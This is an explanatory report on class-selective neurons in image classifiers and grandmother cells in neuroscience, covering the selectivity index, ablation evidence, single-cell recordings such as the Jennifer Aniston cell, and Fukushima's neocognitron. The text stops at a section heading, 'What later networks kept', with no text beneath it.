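# Class-selective neurons in deep networks: why they were thought central and how the view changed

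## What a class-selective neuron is and what was believed about it

A class-selective neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds much more strongly to inputs from one category than to inputs from others. In a network that sorts photographs, such a neuron might be highly active when the photograph shows a cat and nearly inactive otherwise. Most networks trained to recognise images contain neurons like this, and researchers have reported comparable ones in networks that process text.

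For much of the 2010s, many researchers thought class-selective neurons were the key to how deep networks (networks with many layers) recognise categories. The idea drew on neuroscience, where experimenters had found single brain cells that respond to faces, and on striking pictures of what activates individual artificial neurons. Researchers later switched off these neurons, or trained networks to have fewer of them, and found that the networks needed them much less than the pictures had suggested. People had held at least three different beliefs about these neurons, and some have held up better than others.

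### Layers, neurons and feature maps

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs a score for each category in its training data. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, very often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that picture. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the scores tend to agree with the labels, but nobody specifies what a neuron in the middle of the stack should respond to.

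Most of the classifiers in this report are convolutional networks, whose design takes advantage of the input being an image. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of Stanford CS231n course notes, explains that each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and that the layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Sliding one filter across the image produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, which records where and how strongly the filter's pattern occurred.

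This means it can be unclear what counts as one neuron. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each of which produces a 55 by 55 grid of activations. The course notes count every entry in every grid as a neuron, for a total of 290,400. Researchers who study selectivity usually count each filter as one neuron, for a total of 96. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) treats each filter's whole grid, or feature map, as one unit and averages its activation over all positions. This report uses "neuron" in that sense from here on.

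In AlexNet, the argument about class selectivity begins at the output layer, where each neuron stands for one class by design. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the network as five convolutional layers followed by two layers of 4,096 neurons each, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The output layer comes last and has 1,000 neurons, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. For a photograph of a tiger shark, the correct output is a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 in the tiger shark's place and 0 everywhere else, and training pushes the network's output towards that list.

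Engineers assign each neuron in the output layer a class, so finding a cat neuron there is not a discovery. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) excludes the output layer from all its analyses for this reason. The dispute concerns the hidden layers, between the pixels and the output, where no label assigns a class to any particular neuron.

### The selectivity index

To say how class-selective a hidden neuron is, one needs a number. Morcos and colleagues adapted one from neuroscience, where experimenters had long used similar indices to compare a brain cell's responses to different stimuli. The procedure is to show the network many pictures of every class, average the neuron's activation within each class, and compute

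selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest of the class means and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes. Because the usual activation function never gives a negative value, the index runs from 0 to 1. A neuron with the same average activation for every class scores 0, and a neuron that is active for one class only scores 1.

Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 8 for cats and 2 for everything else. Its index is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, so a neuron with an index of 0.6 always has a mean activation four times as high for the class that activates it most as for the rest.

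Suppose a network has ten classes, and one neuron's activation is 4 for every picture from five of them and 0 for every picture from the other five. The highest class mean is 4. The remaining nine classes include four at 4 and five at 0, so their mean is 16/9, or about 1.78. The index is therefore (4 − 1.78) / (4 + 1.78), or about 0.38, a mediocre score, even though the neuron separates the two groups of classes perfectly. If the ten classes are equally common, its activation supplies one bit of information about a picture's class. A neuron that fires only for cats has an index of 1 but supplies about 0.47 bits, because it is inactive for nine pictures in ten, and that only rules out cats.

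The index therefore measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class, not how useful it is for telling classes apart. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron with a little information about every class would score low. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does capture information about several classes, and got qualitatively similar results.

The same example shows two ways a network could represent categories. In a localist code, one neuron stands for one thing, so ten classes take ten neurons. In a distributed code, a pattern over many neurons stands for a thing, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Four five-against-five neurons with suitably chosen splits are enough to give each of the ten classes its own pattern, although none of the four has an index above 0.38. Classification therefore does not require localist hidden layers, and which code real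 networks lean towards is an empirical question.

High values can mislead too. With a thousand classes, a neuron that responds equally to fifty of them and to nothing else has an index of about 0.91, because the other forty-nine hardly raise the mean over the 999 remaining classes. The index also compares averages, so it can hide wide variation among individual pictures. Gale and colleagues examined an AlexNet neuron with an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies, which means its average response to monarchs was about 24 times its average response to other classes. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch pictures did not activate it at all. When the researchers set the threshold that best balanced detecting monarchs against excluding everything else, more than 99% of the pictures above it showed something other than a monarch. This is partly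 because fewer than two in a thousand of the pictures showed monarchs, so even a modest share of the others far outnumbers them. Gale and colleagues think the neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere, and that "butterfly detector" is the wrong name for it.

The literature does not always distinguish selectivity for a class, which is fairly abstract, from selectivity for simpler features. According to Stanford CS231n, filters in the first layer come to respond to edges of a certain orientation or blotches of a certain colour, while filters higher up may respond to honeycomb or wheel-like patterns. An edge neuron can be very selective for its edge, but its class selectivity will be low because edges occur in pictures of every class. A wheel neuron would respond to cars, bicycles and buses, so its class selectivity would be intermediate. Morcos and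 colleagues measured only class selectivity and left open whether their findings extend to selectivity for other features, so evidence against the importance of cat neurons is not by itself evidence against the importance of edge neurons.

### Existence, explanation and need

People who pointed to a cat neuron in a hidden layer were usually claiming more than that it existed. They tended to conflate three claims.

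One is that class-selective neurons exist. The best-known early demonstration is *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), in which Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a very large network on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The neuron that best detected faces distinguished them from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, while always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. Other neurons were sensitive to cat faces and human bodies. How selective such neurons are is open to argument, as the butterfly case shows, but hardly anyone disputes that some hidden neurons respond much more strongly to some classes than to others.

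A bolder claim is that cataloguing these neurons' preferences goes a good way towards explaining what a network is doing. Leavitt and Morcos observe that researchers often offer some measure of selectivity as this kind of explanation. Their companion position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), points out that such an explanation assumes that the neuron is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task and that its behaviour is representative of the network's. Neither assumption follows from the fact that a neuron responds most strongly to cats. The same layer may contain thousands of other neurons, most with no preference anyone can name, and the catalogue leaves them out.

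The third claim is that a network needs class-selective neurons to classify well. Leavitt and Morcos (Meta AI, 2020) questioned this by comparing the network to a car, whose exhaust varies with its speed but does not propel it. Class selectivity might help the network classify, or it might only be a by-product, and observing that it is present is not enough to determine which.

A network can "need" its class-selective neurons in more than one sense. It might rely on its cat neurons even though a network trained differently would have managed without them. Or it might hold several copies of the same vital information, so that losing any one neuron does no harm. The findings vary accordingly. Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's class selectivity is a poor predictor of how much silencing it harms the network, whereas *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*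 (2018) reports that removing one neuron barely affects overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy on certain classes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective neurons in the early and intermediate layers were much more important during the first few passes through the training data than afterwards.

In their position paper, Leavitt and Morcos show how easily the belief can be stated too loosely to test. No experiment could refute the hypothesis that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions, because nobody has said what a foundation is. The prediction that selective neurons should exist if selectivity matters is testable but weak, since the neurons might exist for some other reason. A strong version predicts that silencing neurons selective for curves, say, will lower accuracy on round objects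 in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative hypothesis, that the network may rely more on directions (weighted combinations of many neurons). In that case, silencing a curve-selective direction should do more damage than silencing any single neuron.

Each claim requires its own evidence. Recordings, pictures and measurements of selectivity can establish that class-selective neurons exist, and they can make an explanation look plausible. Testing whether these neurons are necessary requires silencing them or training networks that lack them. Only a comparison with other directions can show whether single neurons were the right thing to examine. The following sections cover this evidence roughly in the order researchers produced it.

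### A belief more often assumed than stated

Few papers state outright that deep networks recognise categories by means of class-selective neurons. More often, researchers implied it by picking out a neuron and showing the images that excite it most. Le and colleagues came closer than most to saying it explicitly. Inspired by the conjecture that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", cells that each respond only to one specific object or person, they asked whether a network could learn such specificity from unlabelled images. They did not test whether the network's performance depended on the face neuron. Morcos and colleagues later noted that neither this study nor several similar ones had tested whether the selective neurons were necessary.

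Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) challenged this view early on, in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They read the recent visualization work as suggesting that networks might consist mainly of grandmother cells, and they objected to the inference. Even if the ten pictures that most excite a neuron all show cats, we still don't know how it responds to other cats. A true grandmother cell for cats would fire strongly for all cats and for nothing else. They applied that standard to the 256 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet-type network and found passable candidates for only a few of 20 object classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, a simple classifier needed about 30 to 40 feature maps to reach 90% of the performance it had with all 256. They concluded that the code was mostly distributed.

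Six years later, researchers still disagreed. Gale and colleagues describe some who reported grandmother cells in certain networks, others who reported "object detectors" that fell short of being grandmother cells, and others who emphasized distributed representations. Gale and colleagues suspected that the disagreement arose partly because researchers used different measures, or studied different networks and tasks, and then compared conclusions as if they had measured the same thing.

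Researchers are still looking for such neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) looks for class-specific neurons in an audio model, using a measure based on how often each class of sound activates a neuron rather than how strongly. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studies large language and vision models, and starts from the premise that most neurons are not easily interpretable. It finds a population of neurons that recur across independently trained models and become more selective as the models grow. These neurons increase in number with model size but make up a shrinking share of the total. Each selects for a coherent concept, which need not be a class.

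## Recordings from single brain cells

Neuroscientists described individual brain cells by the stimuli that excite them decades before researchers did the same for neurons in artificial networks. They found cells that respond to edges, then cells that respond to hands and faces, and eventually one that responded to pictures of a particular actress. When researchers later found a neuron in a trained network that responded to cats, they already had this way of interpreting it.

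### How the method works and what it rewards

Brain cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To record from one cell, an experimenter lowers a very thin insulated wire into the brain until its tip picks up that cell's spikes, then presents stimuli and counts the spikes that follow each one. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, did this in 24 anaesthetised cats, recording from the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, now usually called V1. They shone small spots of light into the eye to map a cell's receptive field, the region of the retina where light changed the cell's firing. They recorded from several hundred cells but based their findings on 45 that they studied for two to nine hours each.

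At that pace an experimenter can try only a tiny fraction of all possible images on any cell, and most of them will have no effect. The sensible strategy is to look for an image that makes the cell fire and then vary it, though finding one can take some luck. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that cells in the cat's visual cortex at first did not respond to the usual circular spots that Hubel and Wiesel showed them. In 1958, after hours on a single cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument, and the cell suddenly "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to a faint line cast across the retina by the edge of the slide.

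This strategy is good for discovering what cells can respond to, but it gives a skewed picture of the population. A cell that never fires for anything the experimenter tries tends to drop out of the sample, and Hubel and Wiesel acknowledged that they might have missed many quiet cells. A successful search also produces a short description, such as "responds to upright edges", which leaves out how the cell responds to nearly everything else. Agrawal and colleagues later made the same complaint about judging an artificial neuron by the ten pictures that activate it most.

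### From spots to edges, and from edges to forms

One of the 1959 cells shows why edges mattered. It responded weakly to a small round spot and not at all to a large spot that covered its whole receptive field. An upright slit of light, one degree wide and eight degrees long, excited it strongly, but the same slit turned on its side had no effect. This was because the receptive field had a narrow upright strip where light excited the cell and a region on either side where light inhibited it. The upright slit filled the strip without touching the regions beside it, while the horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of those regions, so excitation and inhibition cancelled.

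In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) extended this work to 303 cells. They classed 233 as "simple", meaning that a map of the cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions was enough to predict roughly its response to any shape. The other 70 were "complex". A complex cell might respond to a horizontal slit anywhere within a fairly large area, which no map made with small spots could predict.

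Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the brain builds simple and complex cells in stages. Cells in the relay station between the eye and the cortex have round receptive fields. If several of them with fields lined up in a row excite the same cortical cell, that cell responds best to a bar of light lying along the row, which makes it a simple cell. If several simple cells with the same orientation but slightly different positions excite another cell, that cell responds to a bar of that orientation at any of those positions, which makes it a complex cell. Designers of artificial vision networks later borrowed both steps.

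Hubel and Wiesel pointed out that complex cells are in one sense less selective than the simple cells that feed them, because they tolerate changes of position. Specificity therefore does not rise steadily through this hierarchy. They speculated that a set of complex cells might excite a cell of still higher order, which would respond to a particular form across a range of positions and sizes, but they had not recorded such a cell. They had also inferred the wiring from the responses, without observing it, and warned readers not to take their diagrams literally.

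They also acknowledged the difficulty of finding a cell's preferred stimulus. Once small spots no longer work, the experimenter has to search by trial and error, and may overestimate or underestimate how complex the best stimulus is. The problem gets worse further up the hierarchy, where there are more candidate stimuli and experimenters rely more on intuition to choose which ones to try.

### Gnostic units and face cells

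In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski took the speculation much further, as Gross (2002) recounts in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*. Konorski predicted single cells for faces, hands, emotional expressions, animate objects and places, and called them gnostic units. He expected each kind to have its own area of the brain, so that damage to the face area, for instance, would leave a person unable to recognise faces.

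Konorski drew on Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, on experiments in which monkeys had trouble telling visual stimuli apart after surgeons removed part of the temporal lobe, and on patients who could no longer recognise one kind of thing after brain damage. Unlike recordings alone, damage gives evidence about which areas the brain needs for recognition, but those areas contain enormous numbers of cells. A monkey needs its inferior temporal cortex (the lower part of the temporal lobe) to tell objects apart, but this does not imply that any single cell there stands for an object.

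In 1969 and 1972, Gross and his colleagues at MIT reported cells of roughly the predicted kind. The cells were in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys and fired selectively for hands and faces. Gross thought the observations were "probably primed" by familiarity with Konorski's idea, with Hubel and Wiesel's work nearby at Harvard, and with local talk about grandmother cells, so expectations probably helped decide which stimuli the team tried. But other laboratories confirmed and extended the findings from about 1980 onwards.

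A grandmother cell would respond to one individual, whereas a face cell prefers faces in general to other objects. Many people nevertheless took face cells as evidence for grandmother cells, and Konorski thought they confirmed his prediction. Gross reports that even the most selective face cells usually fire for a variety of faces, though more weakly, and that different cells respond to different aspects of a face. A particular person's face could then be represented by a pattern across many face cells. In the terms used for artificial networks, cells can have high class selectivity while the code for individuals within the class is distributed.

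Researchers found little good evidence of cells for fruit or branches, though monkeys should have plenty of them if the brain recognised everything with dedicated cells. Gross suggested that faces are special because monkeys have to distinguish many of them and they all look much alike. Monkeys might have had banana cells too if they had needed to tell individual bananas apart. Training can also make cells in this area highly specific for arbitrary objects, so an animal's experience affects what experimenters find.

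### A joke and a doctrine

The name "grandmother cell" comes from a story that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the story, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds about 18,000 brain cells that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh, in a photograph or in a caricature. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them, and Akakhievitch moves on to grandmother cells.

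People often overlook two details of the joke. First, thousands of cells stand for the mother, so the idea never required a single irreplaceable cell. Gross likewise notes that many grandmother cells could respond to the same grandmother, in which case losing one or two might make no difference. Second, after recording from the cells, Akakhievitch removes them and checks what Portnoy can no longer do, a test that would show whether the cells were necessary.

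Horace Barlow offered a serious alternative in "Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology" (1972). He held that the higher stages of a sensory system represent the world as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible. In his view, relatively few cells are active at any moment, but "each of these says a lot when it is active" (quoted in Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006, *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*).

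Barlow proposed that a small number of cells, rather than one, together represent each percept, because he thought a single cell could not capture the many aspects of something a person sees. A cell that signals only "grandmother", for example, leaves out that she is sitting down, looks cross and has a new hat. He called the cells in such a group cardinal cells. The name plays on "pontifical cell", an older phrase that William James had used for a hypothetical cell at the top of the brain's hierarchy, and reflects that there are more cardinals than popes. Barlow compared what one cell represents to what one word represents, and describing a scene takes several words.

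Barlow's view therefore lies between the extremes. It gives single cells far more meaning than a code where half of all cells are active for any given object, but it still relies on combinations of cells. Papers have not always made this distinction. Waydo and colleagues themselves cite Barlow alongside Konorski when they introduce the idea of a cell that responds to a single object.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

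Researchers can seldom record from single cells in people, but epilepsy surgery sometimes makes it possible. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, doctors may implant electrodes for a week or so to find where the seizures begin. These electrodes can also record from individual cells, as Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) describe in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. The medial temporal lobe includes the hippocampus and amygdala and has a large role in memory.

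Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported the most famous result of this kind in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They worked with eight patients over 21 sessions. In a typical morning session, the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers quickly identified the pictures that had elicited a response. In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of the person or thing in each of those pictures, to test whether the cells were responding to that person or thing or to something peculiar to one photograph.

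The team recorded 993 "units", of which 343 were signals from single cells and 650 were mixtures from several cells that the equipment could not separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture by a strict criterion, which required at least two spikes and a response more than five standard deviations above the unit's background activity. On average, those 132 responded to 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of them responded consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object.

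The cell that made the study famous was in one patient's hippocampus. The patient saw 87 pictures, and the cell fired for all seven that showed Jennifer Aniston alone. It averaged nearly five spikes for each of these and was almost silent for most of the others. A threshold on its response separated these seven pictures from all 80 others. Its selectivity index would have been close to 1. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt.

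A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. Another recording, which combined signals from several cells, showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. These responses are hard to explain by any visual feature the stimuli shared. Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that the responses were compatible with an abstract representation of identity.

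The conclusion is more secure for some cells than for others. Only 8 of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both a person and that person's name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports a higher proportion: of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the matching written name. A visual explanation is still possible for the remaining units. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for one in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*. Across 3,581 cells from 19 patients, they found a code in which cells respond to faces according to shared visual features. By contrast, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that cells in the medial temporal lobe tend to carry little sensory detail, which the rest of the cortex supplies. Each account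 may be right about some cells.

The small number of pictures is a more general limitation. The AlexNet butterfly neuron stopped looking like a monarch detector once Gale and colleagues examined its responses to all their pictures. If they had tested it with only seven monarchs and 80 other pictures, it might well have looked nearly as selective as the Aniston cell.

### How many things would such a cell respond to?

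Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that their Jennifer Aniston cell responded only to her. Eight of their 51 consistent units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. When the team recorded from the Aniston cell again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. They also argued that if each cell responded to only one thing, a set of about 90 pictures would be very unlikely to include that thing. Finding such cells so readily suggests that each responds to many things, most of them not in the pictures.

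Waydo and colleagues turned this argument into an estimate. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that would make a given cell respond. Suppose an experimenter shows a cell *S* pictures and it responds to *s* of them. If every value of *a* was equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

f(a | s) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ × (1 − a)ˢ′, with s′ = S − s

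where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. A cell that responds to one picture in 100 gives a curve that peaks at 1% and has an average of about 2%. A cell that responds to none still gives an average of about 1%, because 100 pictures are too few to rule out a response to one thing in a hundred.

Looking at cells one at a time therefore makes them seem less selective than they may be. Forty cells that all stay silent for the same pictures are stronger evidence of sparseness than one silent cell, so Waydo and colleagues analyzed whole sessions, using the number of pictures that excited at least one recorded cell. They applied the method to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. With the strict criterion for a response, the average estimate of *a* was 0.54%.

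By an earlier estimate, a typical adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects. A cell that responds to 0.54% of them would respond to 54 to 162, which Waydo and colleagues rounded to between 50 and 150 things per cell, including Aniston. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion cells and each thing excites 0.54% of them, a picture of Aniston excites about five million.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The averaged curve peaked at 0.23%, or only 23 to 69 things per cell. A looser criterion for a response raised the average to 1.2%, or 120 to 360 things. The researchers regarded their estimate as an upper bound, because electrodes miss many silent cells and because patients saw pictures of familiar things, which may excite more cells than unfamiliar ones do. They also assumed that all cells are equally selective, which does not fit the data well. At a sparseness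 of 0.54%, their model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session. They found about 8, but nearly as many pictures elicited responses as predicted, so the responses seem to have come from fewer, less selective cells.

Another possibility is that the cells signal that something is familiar or recently seen, rather than representing objects. The relevant total might then be a few hundred things that the patient is currently keeping track of in memory, and 0.54% of a few hundred is one or two. A cell could therefore respond to almost nothing but Aniston for a while without being a permanent Aniston cell.

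### The dispute over grandmother cells

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* that his colleagues had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly (summarized in *Discover* by Zimmer, 2009). He was criticizing psychological models that store knowledge in distributed codes. Supporters of these models often said that they resembled the brain, and Bowers replied that recordings of highly selective cells fit localist models better.

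Bowers defended a more modest theory of grandmother cells than the one most critics had in mind. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he stresses that the theory concerns only familiar things. Nobody had proposed that the brain reserves a cell for every face a person has not yet seen, so the popular objection that the brain would run out of cells for all possible objects does not apply.

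David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had too narrow an idea of distributed codes. A cell in such a code may take part in only a small fraction of all the patterns, rather than half of them, and it will then look highly selective in any experiment that uses a hundred pictures. Selective cells are therefore compatible with a sparse distributed code, and finding more of them does not show which theory is right.

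Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who had both worked on the 2005 study, objected on the basis of the recordings. If a grandmother cell is the only cell for its concept, the theory is almost certainly false, because an electrode would have a negligible chance of finding that one cell among a billion. If many cells respond to one concept and to nothing else, the theory might be true, but no experiment can confirm it, because nobody can test a cell's response to everything. The cells they knew of often responded to a few related things, such as two characters from *Star Wars*. One could call that a cell for the broader concept of Jedi, but the disagreement would then be mostly about terminology.

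Much of the disagreement is about whether a cell represents everything it responds to. Bowers thought it did not have to. In localist models of reading, the unit for "dog" becomes partly active when the input is "hog", yet it represents only "dog". An Aniston cell could likewise respond to Kudrow without representing her. This is a fair point about such models, but it weakens the link between the theory and the recordings. If extra responses are not evidence against a grandmother cell, researchers need another way to determine what the cell represents, such as finding out how the rest of the brain uses its signal.

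Bowers answered both sets of critics in 2010, and the argument has continued. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale again argue that the question is how the visual system identifies familiar things. Martin and Gale also worked on the study of the AlexNet butterfly neuron, which found that the neuron was not a good butterfly detector. A researcher can think neuroscientists should take grandmother cells more seriously and still doubt a particular claim to have found one in a network.

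### Mixed selectivity and populations of cells

Both sides in this dispute were arguing about cells with a clear preference, but many cells have no preference that is easy to describe. For example, a cell in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and working memory, might respond to one object only during one kind of task, and to another object only when it comes second in a sequence. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. An experimenter looking for cells with a clear preferred stimulus would probably exclude such a cell.

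Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that cells responding to mixtures of task features are important and should not be dismissed. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They could still read one aspect of the task from the population's activity after removing individual cells' selectivity for that aspect from the data. The population's activity also varied in fewer independent ways on trials where the monkeys made errors, which suggests that the variety helped them do the task.

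A mixed cell can help in a task like the following. Suppose an animal should press a lever when it sees a cat on the left or a dog on the right, and do nothing otherwise. Let *x* be 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and let *y* be 1 for left and 0 for right. Applying a threshold to a weighted sum of *x* and *y* cannot give the right answer in all four cases. Add a mixed cell whose activity, *m*, is 1 for a cat on the left and 0 otherwise. The sum 1 − *x* − *y* + 2*m* then equals 1 in the two cases where the animal should press and 0 in the other two.

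The selectivity index can also fail to detect mixed selectivity. A cell might fire equally for a cat on the left and a dog on the right, but not for a cat on the right or a dog on the left. If all four cases are equally common, its average response to cats is the same as to dogs, so its index is 0 even though it provides the information the animal needs.

Findings like these encouraged neuroscientists to study populations of cells. As well as looking for the stimulus that excites a cell most, they now test what a simple classifier can decode from the activity of hundreds of cells together. This approach works well for face cells, which were once the best evidence for grandmother cells. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao described faces as points in a space with many dimensions and found that the firing rate of a face cell in a macaque monkey tracks a face's position along a single axis of that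 space. Very different faces can share a position on one axis, so one cell cannot identify a face, but about 200 cells together can locate it in the space quite precisely.

Recent work has nevertheless given the case for single cells some new support. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried to describe individual cells in words, using 438 cells from macaque V1 and 205 from V4, an area midway through the visual system. They screened 1.2 million photographs for each cell using a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict the cell's responses. A language model then read captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and briefly described what they had in common. One V4 cell, for example, responded to a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

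To test a description, the researchers had an image generator produce new pictures from it, adjusted their position, size and rotation, and fed them to the digital twin. For 96.1% of the cells in each area, the best new picture produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural photographs. Random photographs, adjusted in the same way, did so for less than 10% of the cells. Lad and colleagues conclude that single cells with a describable meaning are more common than neuroscientists have tended to assume, though they do not consider the debate settled. They suspect that earlier experiments used too few images to find what many cells respond to.

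There are reasons to be cautious about the size of this effect. The researchers tested the pictures on the digital twins, not on the monkeys. They also kept only cells whose responses the twins predicted well, dropping 16% of the recorded V1 cells and 48% of the V4 cells. Cells that are hard to predict may well be harder to describe too, so the 96.1% figure does not apply to V4 as a whole. The descriptions cover only the extremes of each cell's range and may be a poor guide to its moderate responses. They were also mostly of edges, textures, colours and shapes, and a cell can have an easily understood preference for one of these without being selective for a category such as cats.

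### Whether the brain needs the cell

A recording shows only that a cell's activity correlates with a stimulus, however clear the cell's preference. The brain might use that activity to recognise the person or to store a memory of having seen her, or it might hardly use it at all. Quian Quiroga and colleagues leaned towards the memory explanation, and noted that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally perceive images normally. The best-known candidate for a grandmother cell therefore comes from a region that people may not need to see who is in a picture.

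*Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) goes further and argues that such cells may exist but have no causal effect on recognition. Part of its evidence is a failure to find any reported case of a patient who had lost only the ability to recognise one highly familiar object. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If millions of scattered cells respond to each object, and each of those cells also responds to dozens of others, a stroke or an injury would never destroy recognition of just one object, whether or not the cells were essential. Testing the claim would require Akakhievitch's operation, and no surgeon can locate all the relevant cells in a living person or silence them.

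## Models of vision and the case for distributed codes

Hubel and Wiesel guessed at the wiring by which the cortex builds complex cells out of simple ones, and their account was specific enough to model. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, simulated an extended version in which each cell at the top responded to one shape. A few years later, a group of psychologists and computer scientists argued for nearly the opposite design, a distributed code.

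### The neocognitron

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) set out to build a network that recognises a shape wherever it appears. His earlier network, the cognitron, had treated the same letter in two positions as two different patterns. The neocognitron has a 16-by-16 input grid of light-sensitive cells, followed by three stages. Each stage has a layer of S-cells, which resemble simple cells, and then a layer of C-cells, which resemble complex cells.

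Every S-layer and C-layer contains 24 "cell-planes". All the cells in a plane look for the same feature at different positions, so a plane is an early version of a feature map. Fukushima illustrated the stages with the letter A:

| Layer | Cells per plane | What a cell might respond to |
|---|---|---|
| First S | 16 × 16 | The peak of the A, at one position |
| First C | 10 × 10 | The peak, anywhere in a small area |
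| Second S | 8 × 8 | The peak and two other parts of the A, in the right arrangement |
| Second C | 6 × 6 | The same arrangement, with more freedom of position |
| Third S | 2 × 2 | The whole A, within a large area |
| Third C | 1 | The whole A, anywhere |

An S-cell adds up weighted signals from a patch of the layer below, while an inhibitory cell lowers its output if the patch also contains features that aren't part of the pattern the S-cell detects. Stronger inhibition makes the S-cell more selective but less tolerant of distorted shapes, so Fukushima had to balance the two. A C-cell responds strongly if at least one S-cell in its area does, so its response changes little when a letter shifts slightly. Only the connections into S-cells change during training.

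The network learns without labels. Each time it receives a pattern, the S-cells that receive input from roughly the same place compete, and the most active one wins, with at most one winner per plane. The winner strengthens its connections from active inputs, and every other cell in its plane makes the same change. Planes without a winner do not change. Different planes therefore come to specialise in different features.

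Fukushima showed his network the numerals 0 to 4, twenty times each, at random positions. By the end, each numeral excited exactly one of the 24 C-cells in the last layer, and that cell responded to none of the other four numerals. The responses stayed the same when a numeral was moved or when its shape or size changed modestly. A second network learned to distinguish X, Y, T and Z. The network could also learn ten numerals, but only with carefully chosen settings. Fukushima suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer did not have enough memory to try more.

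Fukushima's diagram of the network matches its last stage with the "grandmother cell". He presented this as a working hypothesis. He knew that some anatomical findings contradicted Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, and that Hubel and Wiesel had not said what lay beyond the cells they had studied. To fill that gap, he drew partly on the cells responding to hands that Gross and his colleagues had found in monkeys.

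The one-numeral cells emerged during training, but the learning rule made other outcomes unlikely. In the last S-layer, all the cells compete in a single group, so each presentation has only one winner and only one plane learns from it. The experiment shows that a hierarchy with grandmother cells at the top can recognise simple shapes, but it is weak evidence that a network would develop such cells without this kind of competition.

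The neocognitron is also only partly localist. A plane that detects peaks can help recognize other shapes besides the letter A, and Fukushima expected this sharing to keep the number of planes manageable as the number of shapes grew.

### What later networks kept

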